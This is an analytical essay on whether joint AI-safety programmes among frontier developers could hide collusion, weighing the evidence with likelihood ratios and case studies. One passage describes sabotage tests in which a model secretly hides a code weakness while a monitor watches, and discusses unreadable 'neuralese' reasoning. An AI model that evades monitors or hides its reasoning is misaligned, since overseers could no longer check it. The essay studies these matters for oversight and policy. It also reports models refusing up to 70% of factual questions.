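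The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, went a little further in January 2026. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) recommends "industry norms" for keeping models' reasoning readable. Under these norms, all else equal, developers should avoid training a model's reasoning to look nice, and should prefer designs that need written reasoning until researchers can inspect other designs equally well. They might also reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

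These recommendations concern choices that competition between developers would normally settle. But the brief says other considerations may override them, so each developer can still decide for itself. An investigator would need more than the brief to prove a binding agreement. A message asking every member to confirm that it had abandoned an unreadable design would be much stronger evidence, as would a system for checking that each member had done so.

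A binding promise to keep models' reasoning readable would have an obvious safety purpose. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe keeping it readable as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers did so, but any one of them might stop for fear that a rival would stop first and offer the same performance at a lower price. The paper suggests voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy or international agreements as possible solutions.

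Such a promise would also worry a competition enforcer, because it would work by preventing any member from winning customers with a cheaper design. The car makers in the AdBlue case agreed not to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the developers would similarly be agreeing not to build models that reason more efficiently than a readable model can. The developers would have a far better safety reason than the car makers did, but under *Professional Engineers* an American court might still reject an argument that treats competition as the source of the danger.

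### What readable reasoning costs

How much the promise to keep reasoning readable restricts competition depends on how much performance the members would give up. Delaney and colleagues call this loss the "monitorability tax". The evidence so far suggests that some ways of keeping reasoning readable reduce performance only modestly, but nobody has measured how much performance members would lose by giving up the most promising alternatives.

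When DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model, early versions mixed languages in their reasoning, so the company added a reward for staying in one language. It reported in 2025 that the reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, published in December 2025, examined a company's choice between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can sometimes match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. Customers might therefore pay more or wait longer for equally good answers.

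Neither finding measures what a developer would lose by promising never to train against the reasoning. DeepSeek's reward was a kind of training on the reasoning, so a badly worded promise could prohibit training that makes reasoning more readable. OpenAI compared models of different sizes, not companies with and without such a promise.

Estimates of how much efficiency AI developers would gain from unreadable designs are mostly guesses. For *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post by someone who helped write *Policy Options*, the team asked an informal group of technical safety researchers for their estimates. The median guess was that reasoning in internal numbers would be ten times as efficient by the time AI reached roughly human-level general ability, but the answers varied hugely. At that rate, a task that cost $1 with readable reasoning would cost 10 cents with unreadable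 reasoning. The post suggests that companies might not accept readable reasoning if it cost more than about three times as much.

The promise might also fail to keep the reasoning readable. According to the post, some reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model was already hard to decipher, with phrases such as "glean disclaim disclaim synergy", even though o3 was not one of the experimental designs that reason in internal numbers. An enforcer could reasonably ask how much safety customers gained in return for the lost competition.

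The companies' defence is difficult because their need for a joint promise grows with the harm it could do to customers. If keeping reasoning readable makes a company's models hardly any less competitive, a joint promise restricts competition very little, but the companies hardly need one, because each can keep its reasoning readable without losing customers. If it makes the models much less competitive, a joint promise may be the only way, short of a law, to stop the companies from abandoning readable reasoning. But customers would then lose the most from the promise, and each member would be most tempted to break it.

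Internal experiments could show which of these situations the companies thought they were in. Suppose a member's tests had found that an unreadable design gave the same answers at a third of the cost but defeated every monitor the company tried. Those results would support both the safety reason for a ban and the claim that the ban harmed customers. If the tests had found the cheaper design just as easy to monitor by other means, the safety reason would be much weaker.

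### Publishing readability scores

Developers could protect some of the same oversight by publishing scores for how readable their models' reasoning is. Customers and governments could then reject a model that scored badly, and companies could compete to score well.

Researchers have already developed much of what companies need to test whether a model's reasoning can be monitored. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes several kinds of test. In one, testers alter a question, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected the answer. The team released most of the test data and its scoring code in April 2026, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a cheaper method, in which an ordinary language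 model judges whether the reasoning is understandable and includes the steps needed to reach the answer. A company can use either method to see how a change in training affects its own model, without telling a rival what the change was.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers let outsiders examine their models' reasoning and publish four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour a monitor catches, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor catch it. The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

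Disclosure is a weaker protection than a promise. Most customers may care more about price than about whether somebody can read the model's reasoning, and a developer could publish a terrible score and sell the model anyway. But rivals who agreed to a joint ban without first trying disclosure would find it harder to argue that they needed the ban. They would have a much stronger case if they had published scores for a year and every member's score had fallen.

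### Common conditions for release

Limits on training don't guarantee a safe model, so researchers may also want to agree on conditions a finished model must meet. A forum post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, proposes that developers agree not to use a model, even inside their own companies, if it could carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The post proposes this instead of a direct ban on "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

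To test whether a model could fool its monitor, a developer gives it an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, such as repairing a program while hiding a weakness in it. A monitor of similar ability watches for anything suspicious. The developer tries hard to bring out the model's best attempt, because the test measures what the model can do, even if it would not normally do it. A company whose model fools the monitor could improve its monitoring and test again, so the condition does not permanently limit the model's abilities.

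The safety argument is that a model able to evade every check shouldn't have access to a company's computers. But developers also use new models to write code and do research, so a limit on internal use could slow down their next products. One reply supported the proposal but called it "somewhat of a capability cap". An investigator who found that phrase in a company's messages might take it for a confession, but here it appeared in an open discussion about safety.

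Another respondent preferred a direct ban on unreadable designs, fearing that a company that had spent heavily on a model would dispute a bad test result and find a way to call the model safe. A ban would settle the matter before training began. It would also be more restrictive, because a company could not use the design even if it found an excellent way to monitor it. The respondent also suggested a narrower alternative, in which companies publish how well they can monitor the models they use internally and a third party checks the results.

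Joint release conditions can reveal a lot about members' plans. Under the pausing scheme by Alaga and Schuett discussed earlier, a company has to decide whether its model resembles one that failed, so it needs to know something about the failed model's size, abilities or training. The scheme also asks developers not to publish related research during the pause, so outsiders might be unable to find out what the danger was or check whether it justified the delay.

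A shared auditor could keep most of those details private, but one company's failure would still delay the others. Felstead proposes that Congress allow joint pauses under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act if they respond to a specific danger through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A pause without an end date, or one that only the participating companies could review, would be much easier to misuse.

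Each developer can also set its own conditions and let outsiders check them. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said his company would do the same. When rivals publicly copy a good idea, they are competing normally unless they also agreed that neither would act without the other.

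Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. He may have meant that OpenAI could let in evaluators and improve its own safeguards without anyone's permission. The subscribers suing the companies interpret the remark less favourably. Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that they built their complaint from public statements, including this one. The remark alone can't show which reading is right, because it does not specify what OpenAI would do together with its rivals.

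Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The body could act as an intermediary, keeping each developer's results from its rivals and giving every developer the same test. But if the largest developers controlled its rules, they could choose a standard that a smaller company could not afford to meet, or delay approval of a competitor's model. An investigator would want to know who can vote on a release and whether a company can appeal.

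OpenAI's charter makes a more unusual commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project if it comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Felstead points out that a company can decide alone to stop competing, but it can hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies worked out the details, they might have an agreement to limit output, even though OpenAI had published its intention years earlier.

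### Innocent and suspicious readings

The table gives both readings of each step and the piece of evidence most likely to show which is right.

| Step | Innocent reading | Suspicious reading | Best evidence to separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tests for dangerous abilities | Members need results they can compare | Members want to know how good rivals' next models are | The list of people who received detailed scores |
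| Shared attack findings | An attack on one model threatens all of them | Attack reports carry news of rivals' features and dates | The original reports, set beside the minimum needed to reproduce each attack |
| Shared safeguards | A good filter protects everyone's customers sooner | Members stop competing on how strict or convenient their products are | Records of who chose each company's filter setting |
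| Shared safety training methods | A better method makes every model safer | Members pool commercial methods so that nobody gains a lead | The recipients' experiment logs, which show whether they measured dangerous behaviour |
| Common limits on training | Members want to keep reasoning that monitors can read | Members want to stop anyone from using a cheaper design | Tests from before the agreement showing whether the banned training made models harder to monitor |
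| Common conditions for release | A model that fails is too dangerous to release | The leading company has to wait for the others | What happened when a model passed, and whether its developer could release it without asking the others |

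## Weighing the signals together in a worked investigation

After going through the agendas, messages, attendance lists and launch plans, an investigator may have several suspicious signs, each with a possible innocent explanation. How much they prove together depends partly on how common pretexts are. A few odd signs are probably a coincidence if only one joint programme in a thousand is a pretext, but they are much more worrying if one in three is.

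### How often joint research serves collusion

Counting the cartels that enforcers have caught can't show how common pretexts are, because successful cartels stay hidden. The economist Michelle Sovinsky, who earlier published as Michelle Goeree, instead studied how companies reacted when collusion became riskier. In 1993 the US Justice Department made it much easier for a cartel member to escape punishment by confessing. Only the first company to confess could receive full amnesty, but amnesty was now automatic for that company and its employees if no investigation had begun, and the company could still qualify if one had. Applications for amnesty rose from about one a year to more than one a month.

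The reform did not change what companies could learn by doing research together. If they joined research ventures only for the research, they should have kept joining at the same rate. Goeree and Helland (2012) examined this in a working paper, *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* The final version, by Sovinsky under the same title, covers ventures that companies reported to the US government between 1986 and 2001. It estimates how likely a company was to join each venture open to it, allowing for factors such as the company's size and research spending.

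After the reform, that likelihood fell by an average of 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. It was already low before the reform. In the broadest group of computer companies, the chance of joining a particular venture in a given year was about 1%, and the reform cut it by roughly 0.3 percentage points.

Sovinsky chose these industries because rivals in them often shared ventures and had faced competition cases, so the results may not apply to research in general. In a sample from all industries, the fall was only 1.5% to 4%. The estimate also changed from an earlier version by Sovinsky and Helland, which reported an average fall of 30%.

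Two checks support the view that collusion was part of the reason. When Sovinsky pretended the reform had happened in a different year, the effect almost disappeared. The fall was also generally larger for ventures whose members had a greater combined market share and so would gain most from colluding. But she warns that other events in the mid-1990s, such as the dot-com boom, may explain some of the change. Some companies may also have avoided honest ventures because any regular contact with rivals now looked more dangerous.

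Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, looked at how companies' market shares changed after they joined a research joint venture. Members that collude sell less at higher prices and lose customers to companies outside the venture, whereas members that become more efficient through the research should gain customers. A fall in the members' market share therefore suggests that collusion outweighed any gain from the research.

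The team started from 785 ventures that companies had registered between 1985 and 1999 and found no significant overall effect on market share. Companies whose partners were not competitors gained about 3.4 percentage points, as one would expect if the research was useful. For companies that partnered with competitors, the result depended on how many rivals they met across all their ventures. Those in small networks showed no significant change, but those in the largest quarter of networks lost about 2.8 points.

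Counting all the ventures matters because a company can meet different rivals in each. In 1999 the oil company Chevron met 9 of its 31 competitors through research ventures, but no more than 5 in any one. An investigator of an AI programme should similarly count the other forums where the same developers meet.

Duso and colleagues estimated that collusion became likely once a company's network included more than 18% of its direct competitors. Of the 678 companies that had joined ventures with competitors, 198 passed that level at some point. Those 198 companies did not necessarily collude, because the threshold is an average and the team did not investigate them individually. The published version, *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), also concluded that large networks of competitors tend to lead to collusion.

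The 18% threshold is not much use for frontier AI. The typical industry in the data had 34 companies. In an industry of six developers, a company that works with two of the others is far above the threshold. The method also works only if companies outside the venture can win customers from its members, so it would miss collusion in a programme that every major developer had joined.

A laboratory experiment can get closer to showing cause and effect. In *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?* (Suetens, 2008), 114 students played companies in 57 competing pairs. They set a price in each of 35 rounds, and every five rounds they chose how much to invest in research that lowered their costs. Some pairs could sign binding contracts on research, but nobody could make an agreement on prices. The students did not know who their competitor was.

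Suetens measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level that would earn the pair the most money together. Pairs that never had the option of a contract averaged about 0.2. While a research contract was in force, the average was 0.49 if each company kept the benefits of its own research, and 0.41 if its rival received them in full. The same pairs charged more in rounds with a contract than in rounds without one. Agreeing on research seems to have helped the students trust each other not to undercut.

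Real companies can talk to each other, so Suetens regards the laboratory effect as a minimum. But the students competed by setting prices, and *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot* (Suetens and Potters, 2025) found that such experiments often produce more tacit collusion than those in which companies choose how much to sell. The students also colluded tacitly, which section 1 of the Sherman Act does not prohibit.

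None of this research shows what share of joint ventures are pretexts. Sovinsky's 41% is a fall in the likelihood of joining, and a company may have joined mainly for the research while also valuing the chance to collude. The market-share results average honest and dishonest ventures together. In the experiment, the research contracts were real and nobody used them as cover, so it shows how honest cooperation can raise prices. Finding the true share would require thoroughly investigating a random sample of ventures, which nobody appears to have done.

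### What a likelihood ratio measures

An investigator can still ask how much each piece of evidence should change an initial estimate. Suppose that 60% of pretexts expand their agendas into training methods. That sounds incriminating until the investigator learns that 40% of genuine programmes do the same. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the sign in a pretext ÷ chance of seeing it in a genuine programme

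The ratio here is 60 ÷ 40, so the sign appears 1.5 times as often in pretexts as in genuine programmes. A ratio of 1 would mean that the sign is equally common in both and isn't evidence either way. A ratio below 1 would be evidence that the programme is genuine.

The investigator turns the initial estimate into odds so that it can be multiplied by the ratio. A 10% chance of pretext means one pretext for every nine genuine programmes, or odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6. That is one pretext in every seven programmes, so the chance has risen from 10% to about 14%.

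### A three-developer programme

Every number in this file is illustrative, including the starting estimate of 10%.

Three developers announce in January that they will test whether their AI agents delete files they were told to keep. In June they begin comparing how each company trains its agents. In August one company's head of product starts coming to the meetings, and nobody can explain why. In September, soon after a meeting, two of the companies postpone their next models.

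The investigator gives the growth of the agenda a ratio of only 1.5, because genuine safety research often leads to training methods too. The head of product's involvement gets 3, because genuine programmes have less need for someone in that job. The postponed launches get 2, because delays have many innocent causes.

Later the investigator finds a message from a senior vice-president to the company's chief executive: "The safety group is our cover. Nobody asks why we're all in one room." Staff at a genuine programme would rarely write this, even as a joke, so the investigator gives the message a ratio of 20.

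| Evidence | Illustrative ratio | Odds of pretext afterwards | Chance of pretext afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Agenda grows into training methods | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | 14% |
| Head of product attends without explanation | 3 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| Launches move after a meeting | 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Message calls the programme cover | 20 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

The same result may be easier to see by counting a hypothetical 100,000 programmes, of which 10,000 are pretexts and 90,000 are genuine. The agenda grows in 6,000 of the pretexts and 36,000 of the genuine programmes. A head of product also attends without explanation in 1,800 of those pretexts and 3,600 of those genuine programmes. Launches then move in 720 of each, so a programme with all three signs is equally likely to be a pretext or genuine. If the message turns up in 180 of the 720 pretexts and only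 9 of the 720 genuine programmes, about 95% of the programmes with all four signs are pretexts.

The starting estimate makes a big difference, and the research on joint ventures does not provide one. The next table keeps the ratios the same and changes only that estimate.

| Starting estimate | After the first three signs | After the message as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 79% |
| 10% | 50% | 95% |
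| 30% | 79% | 99% |

Two investigators could therefore agree about every document in the file and still disagree about whether the programme is probably a pretext. The message narrows the disagreement because it is much stronger evidence than the other signs. If the investigator had only the first three signs, reporting a range from 16% to 79% would be more honest than reporting a single figure of 50%.

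The ratio for the message also depends on who wrote it. A junior researcher who wrote the same words may only have been guessing from the head of product and the delays. The investigator has already counted those facts, so the message would add little. With a ratio of 2 instead of 20, it would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%.

A search that finds no such message should lower the estimate slightly. In the example with 100,000 programmes, three quarters of the pretexts that reached the last stage had no such message, so finding none after a thorough search would reduce the chance of pretext from 50% to about 43%. The reduction should be smaller if the company had taught its staff to keep awkward subjects out of writing.

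### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the ratios works only if each new sign adds evidence that the earlier ones did not. Suppose the investigator learns that the head of product came because the agenda had grown, and that people in that job never attend programmes that keep to their original subject. The head of product's presence then implies that the agenda has grown, so the ratio of 3 already includes any evidence from that growth, and multiplying it by 1.5 counts the growth twice.

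Without the 1.5, the first three signs multiply the starting odds by 6 instead of 9. The odds become 6 to 9, so the chance of pretext is 40%, not 50%. After the message, the chance is about 93%, close to the earlier answer. Double counting matters most when a case depends on several weak signs.

The correction can also work the other way. If every company sends its head of product as soon as a programme begins to discuss training, whether or not the programme is honest, the attendance adds no evidence beyond the agenda growth. The investigator should then keep the ratio of 1.5 for the agenda growth and drop the 3 for the attendance, which leaves a 25% chance of pretext before considering the message. To decide which ratio to drop, the investigator has to find out how companies normally choose whom to send.

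A long list of suspicions can make this error much worse. Ten independent signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 10% estimate to about 87%. But if all ten come from one decision to discuss training methods, they should raise it only to 14%. That decision might produce a new agenda item, a larger budget, two extra attendees, a shared folder and a series of calls, and an investigator could easily list each as a separate sign.

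Before multiplying the ratios, it helps to draw a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever it caused. The investigator should estimate one ratio for each group of signs that share a cause. In the three-developer file, the launches may belong in the same group too, because the delay would be another result of the agenda growth if the discussion of training revealed a fault that both companies had to fix.

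### A second file with open publication

Three other developers run a similar programme, and their agenda also expands to include training methods. But they publish all their results, including the training methods, as soon as they have checked them. The file contains no unexplained involvement by a head of product, no postponed launches and no message about cover. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

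The agenda growth again has a ratio of 1.5. Publication has a ratio of 0.3, as it would if 60% of genuine programmes published everything and only 18% of pretexts did. Together the two signs multiply the starting odds of pretext by 0.45, which lowers the chance of pretext from 10% to just under 5%. An investigator who looked only at agendas would have given both programmes a 14% chance of being a pretext.

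Publication is evidence of a genuine purpose because developers outside the programme can use the methods at once, so the members gain no lasting advantage over them. Outside researchers can also check the quality of the work, which makes it harder for a programme to hide that it did very little.

A ratio below 0.3 would be too low because the members could publish excellent papers as cover while privately agreeing on launch dates. The investigator should also compare the publications with the experiment logs. If the members published their test scores but withheld their training methods or released them only after a year, a ratio of about 0.8 might be fairer. The chance of pretext would then be about 12%, slightly higher than at the start.

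If the vice-president's message turned up in the second file, it would raise the estimate from 5% to 50%, compared with 95% in the first. The estimate is lower, even though the words are the same, because a programme that has published all its work gives the investigator more reason to suspect that the writer was joking or did not know much about it. The next step would be to ask what the writer meant.

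### The cost of each mistake

An investigator reviewing files like these could mistake a genuine programme for a pretext, which may stop useful safety work, or clear a pretext and leave customers to pay for the coordination.

Stopping honest work can do harm. When rivals in Suetens's experiment benefited fully from each other's research, pairs invested an average of 17.4 if they could sign contracts and 10.6 if they could not. Safety research may lose investment in the same way, because its findings also spread easily. The harm also extends beyond the programme under investigation, because lawyers at other companies will hear about the case and grow more cautious. Members of the Frontier Model Forum were already this cautious about distillation.

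Missing a cartel is expensive as well. Sovinsky cites an estimate that modern international cartels raised prices by 28%. One of them fixed the price of lysine, an animal-feed additive, and overcharged customers by more than $200 million worldwide. The damage from an AI slowdown would be harder to measure.

In the economic model behind Suetens's experiment, joint research with full spillovers raises total welfare, the combined benefit to customers and companies, by about 7% if the companies keep competing on price. If the research leads them to collude fully on price, welfare is about 12% lower than with no cooperation. As a rough guide, then, missing full collusion is worse than blocking an honest venture, but the model leaves out everyone else who might benefit from safety work.

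How sure an enforcer should be before acting depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be. Let p be the chance that the programme is a pretext, M the harm from missing a pretext and W the harm from wrongly acting against a genuine programme. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, when p is above W ÷ (W + M).

The table applies this rule with invented costs. It assumes that missing a pretext would cost $20 million and that each step alone would end any coordination.

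| Step | Cost if the programme is genuine | Chance of pretext that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | $2 million | 9% |
| Keep launch plans out of the meetings | $5 million | 20% |
| Close the programme | $60 million | 75% |

In the first file, the agenda growth alone would justify asking for documents. The first three signs together, even at the corrected figure of 40%, would justify keeping launch plans out of the meetings, but only the message would justify closing the programme. The second file, at just under 5%, would not justify any of these steps.

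If the tests might prevent a catastrophe, wrongly closing the programme could cost far more than $60 million. If it cost $980 million, the enforcer would need to be 98% sure before closing it, and even the first file would not be enough. That is a good reason to choose a remedy that stops the suspicious conduct and lets the tests continue, as the American car makers' settlement did with basic research.

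In research on joint ventures, Duso and colleagues recommend examining the actual effects of large research networks among competitors, and Sovinsky suggests closer scrutiny when the members have a high combined market share. A programme that includes most frontier developers would meet both descriptions, which supports examining it more closely than others. It might also be the most useful kind for safety, because a test or warning would reach nearly every advanced model.

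### Why a probability does not replace the legal standard

The cost calculation can help an agency decide what to investigate, but a court can't ban something just because there is a 40% chance that it is harmful. The agency still has to prove a violation, and a pretext alone does not count as one.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that 80% of pretexts involve an unlawful agreement and 5% of genuine programmes do. The chance of an unlawful agreement would then be about 76% in the first file, where the chance of pretext is 95%, and about 9% in the second. More than half of that 9% comes from the possibility that the programme is genuine but its members also made an unlawful agreement, as the European car makers did. An investigator who closed the second file only because the safety work was real would be ignoring that possibility.

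A court should not apply the civil standard, "more likely than not", by checking whether this calculation reaches 51%, because the result depends too heavily on the starting estimate. With a starting estimate of 10%, the first three signs bring the chance of pretext to exactly 50%, and with 11% they bring it to 53%. A company could therefore lose a lawsuit because somebody changed a guess by one percentage point.

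The starting estimate would also be unfair as evidence, because it describes what other companies have done and the developers couldn't test it by cross-examination. A court has to decide whether these three developers made an agreement. The first three signs include no promise or exchange of dates between rivals, so they might not get a plaintiff past summary judgment, even if an investigator put the chance of pretext at 79%. The message is much stronger evidence of pretext, but it doesn't record an agreement either.

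The calculation is more useful for deciding what to look for next. At 50%, one more sign with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimate only to 60%, so another month of counting agenda items would change little. A record of the three companies exchanging launch dates could change the estimate much more, and a court could use it as direct evidence of what they told each other. The investigator should write down the ratio for each kind of evidence before opening the files, and ask a colleague to do the same separately. If one gives the postponed launches a ratio of 2 and the other gives them 10, they need to find out how often developers postpone launches for ordinary reasons.

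## What the public record shows about cooperation among AI developers

AI developers have published very little about what happens when they work together, compared with their reasons for doing so. Outsiders can read announcements, joint results and one lawsuit, but not the minutes, attendance lists, private messages or launch plans that an investigator would demand first. Of the four signals, scope drift is the easiest to check from outside, because a programme's stated purposes and later activities tend to be public.

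### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders gave it four purposes: to advance safety research, to identify good practices, to share knowledge with governments, academics and others, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. Almost any joint project on AI would fit one of these, so the forum's early work is a better baseline than its stated purposes. In that period, the forum mainly published advice on testing and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers.

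In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can compare jailbreaks while revealing little about their products, but a warning about capabilities can reveal much more. If a developer warns that its next model can hack into a bank without help, rivals learn that a strong coding model is coming. The forum does not publish these warnings, so outsiders can't tell whether they include model names or dates.

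In 2026 the cooperation extended to detecting distillation, which here means copying a model by training another on its answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since shared information through the forum to help detect such copying.

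AI developers have a good reason to work together to detect copying of their models. Suppose a copier sends 30,000 requests to each of three developers, and each developer investigates only groups of accounts that send at least 50,000. None of them notices, although the copier has collected 90,000 answers. If the developers compare the technical signs of copying, they can catch it without discussing prices or launch dates.

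This work is quite different from the forum's early activities. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, which is a safety problem, but it may also be cheaper, which hurts the members commercially and benefits their customers. Members can sincerely have both safety and commercial reasons to prevent copying, but their reasons matter less than what they do with the information. Members who each decide for themselves which accounts to close are acting roughly like shopkeepers who warn each other about a shoplifter. If they agree on a list of customers that none of them will serve, however, they have organised a boycott and will need to justify it.

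The forum's director testified that members had not discussed how to counter distillation. This supports the view that their cooperation was genuinely about safety, because companies using safety as a cover would have little reason to avoid the most valuable topic. However, the testimony also helped the case for changing the law, so an investigator would want to compare it with the minutes.

The forum's January 2026 advice on keeping models' reasoning readable went further by addressing how members train their models. But the forum took up each new subject after researchers had publicly described a related problem, and every developer was free to ignore the advice. The public evidence is therefore still consistent with a genuine safety programme. Two of the signals can't be checked, because the forum doesn't publish who attends its working meetings or when they take place, so nobody can compare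 the dates with launches.

### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and on August 27 they published the results together. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already available to the public. The testers accessed them through the kind of API business customers use, with some of the outer safeguards switched off.

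Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and weapons. OpenAI's researchers found that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more mistakes. A customer choosing between the companies could use both findings. Rivals who wanted to stop competing on safety would be unlikely to publish each other's failures.

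Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, only weeks after the tests. The timing might suggest coordination, and without the companies' earlier launch plans, nobody can rule out that one of them changed its date. But launches this close together are also consistent with competition, and the tests covered older models, so neither company got a direct view of what the other was about to release.

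Around the beginning of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. It said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. An investigator would hope to find this kind of separation between safety work and a rival's product development.

Outsiders still don't know what the companies promised each other beforehand or what their staff discussed privately. Even so, the innocent explanation is strongest for this programme, because its scope was narrow, researchers did the work and both companies published what they found.

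### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair weaknesses in important software, and called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Madhavi Singh wrote in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the group had more than 40 members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and JPMorganChase.

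Singh warns that the group could become "a front for an illegal cartel". One of her two main concerns is that members share technical data and good practices privately, which could align their market behaviour. The other is that members have a tool their competitors lack. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while a smaller browser company could not, leaving the smaller company's product more exposed once similar models reached the public. The security firm CrowdStrike was a member, but many of its smaller competitors were not.

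Most members of Glasswing use AI models but do not build frontier models, so the arrangement is more like a supplier choosing its first customers than a meeting of rival developers. Google is an exception, because it sells the competing Gemini models. OpenAI and Meta were not members. Singh says it is unclear how the members were chosen. This is legally important because a company can normally decide alone whom to supply, so her suggestion that the exclusion might be illegal per se needs evidence that members helped decide whom to leave out.

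Even a joint exclusion is not always illegal per se. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office-supply shop. The US Supreme Court refused to condemn the expulsion automatically, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed. A plaintiff might argue that Mythos was something competitors needed and could not get elsewhere.

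The safety reason for the restriction has some independent support. Singh mentions critics who saw the warnings about Mythos as marketing, and recalls that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 over dangers that did not appear on the expected scale. But Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The jump in exploitation is a reason to keep the model from criminals. The unclear gain in finding flaws weakens Singh's worry about a head start, because members may have had less of an advantage in repairing their products than she feared.

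The exclusive period was also fairly short. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use on June 9, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A permanent restriction would have been much harder to explain as allowing time to repair software. However, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so a small security firm outside the group may still have lacked equal access.

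Singh does not present evidence that members misused the project. She proposes that such groups ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, and notes that the department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies cooperating on medical supplies. The department could check that members used the model only for security and not to improve their own products. An investigator could check the same thing in the usage logs. If a member's staff used Mythos mostly to repair old code, the declared purpose was probably real, but if they used it to write new features, the project had moved away from that purpose.

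### September 2026 by date

The events of September 2026 are harder to judge because the companies' leaders spoke openly about slowing down. The plaintiffs' version comes mainly from Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026) and from Stan and Huamani. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) covers the talks that had already begun, and Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) gives the dates of the White House accord and the FTC inquiry.

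| Date | Event | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sign a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and ask for government help | Whether they spoke for their employers |
| September 12 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes that developers coordinate on pace. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind respond with approval | How much slower, from when, and who would check |
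| September 14 | Altman says AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption | What OpenAI would do together with its rivals |
| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirms several weeks of work with Anthropic and Google | Who took part and what they discussed |
| September 18 | Four subscribers sue in *Buist v. Anthropic* | Whether any private evidence supports them |
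| September 29 | Technology leaders sign an accord on AI at the White House | Whether they agreed on anything beyond its text |
| September 30 | News breaks of an FTC inquiry into AI companies | Whether it will examine their cooperation |

If, as Lehane said, the companies had been working together for several weeks by September 15, they started before Amodei published his essay, and the replies of September 12 may not have been spontaneous. The essay may have made public something the companies had already discussed. It is equally possible that their private work dealt with ordinary safety questions and had nothing to do with pace.

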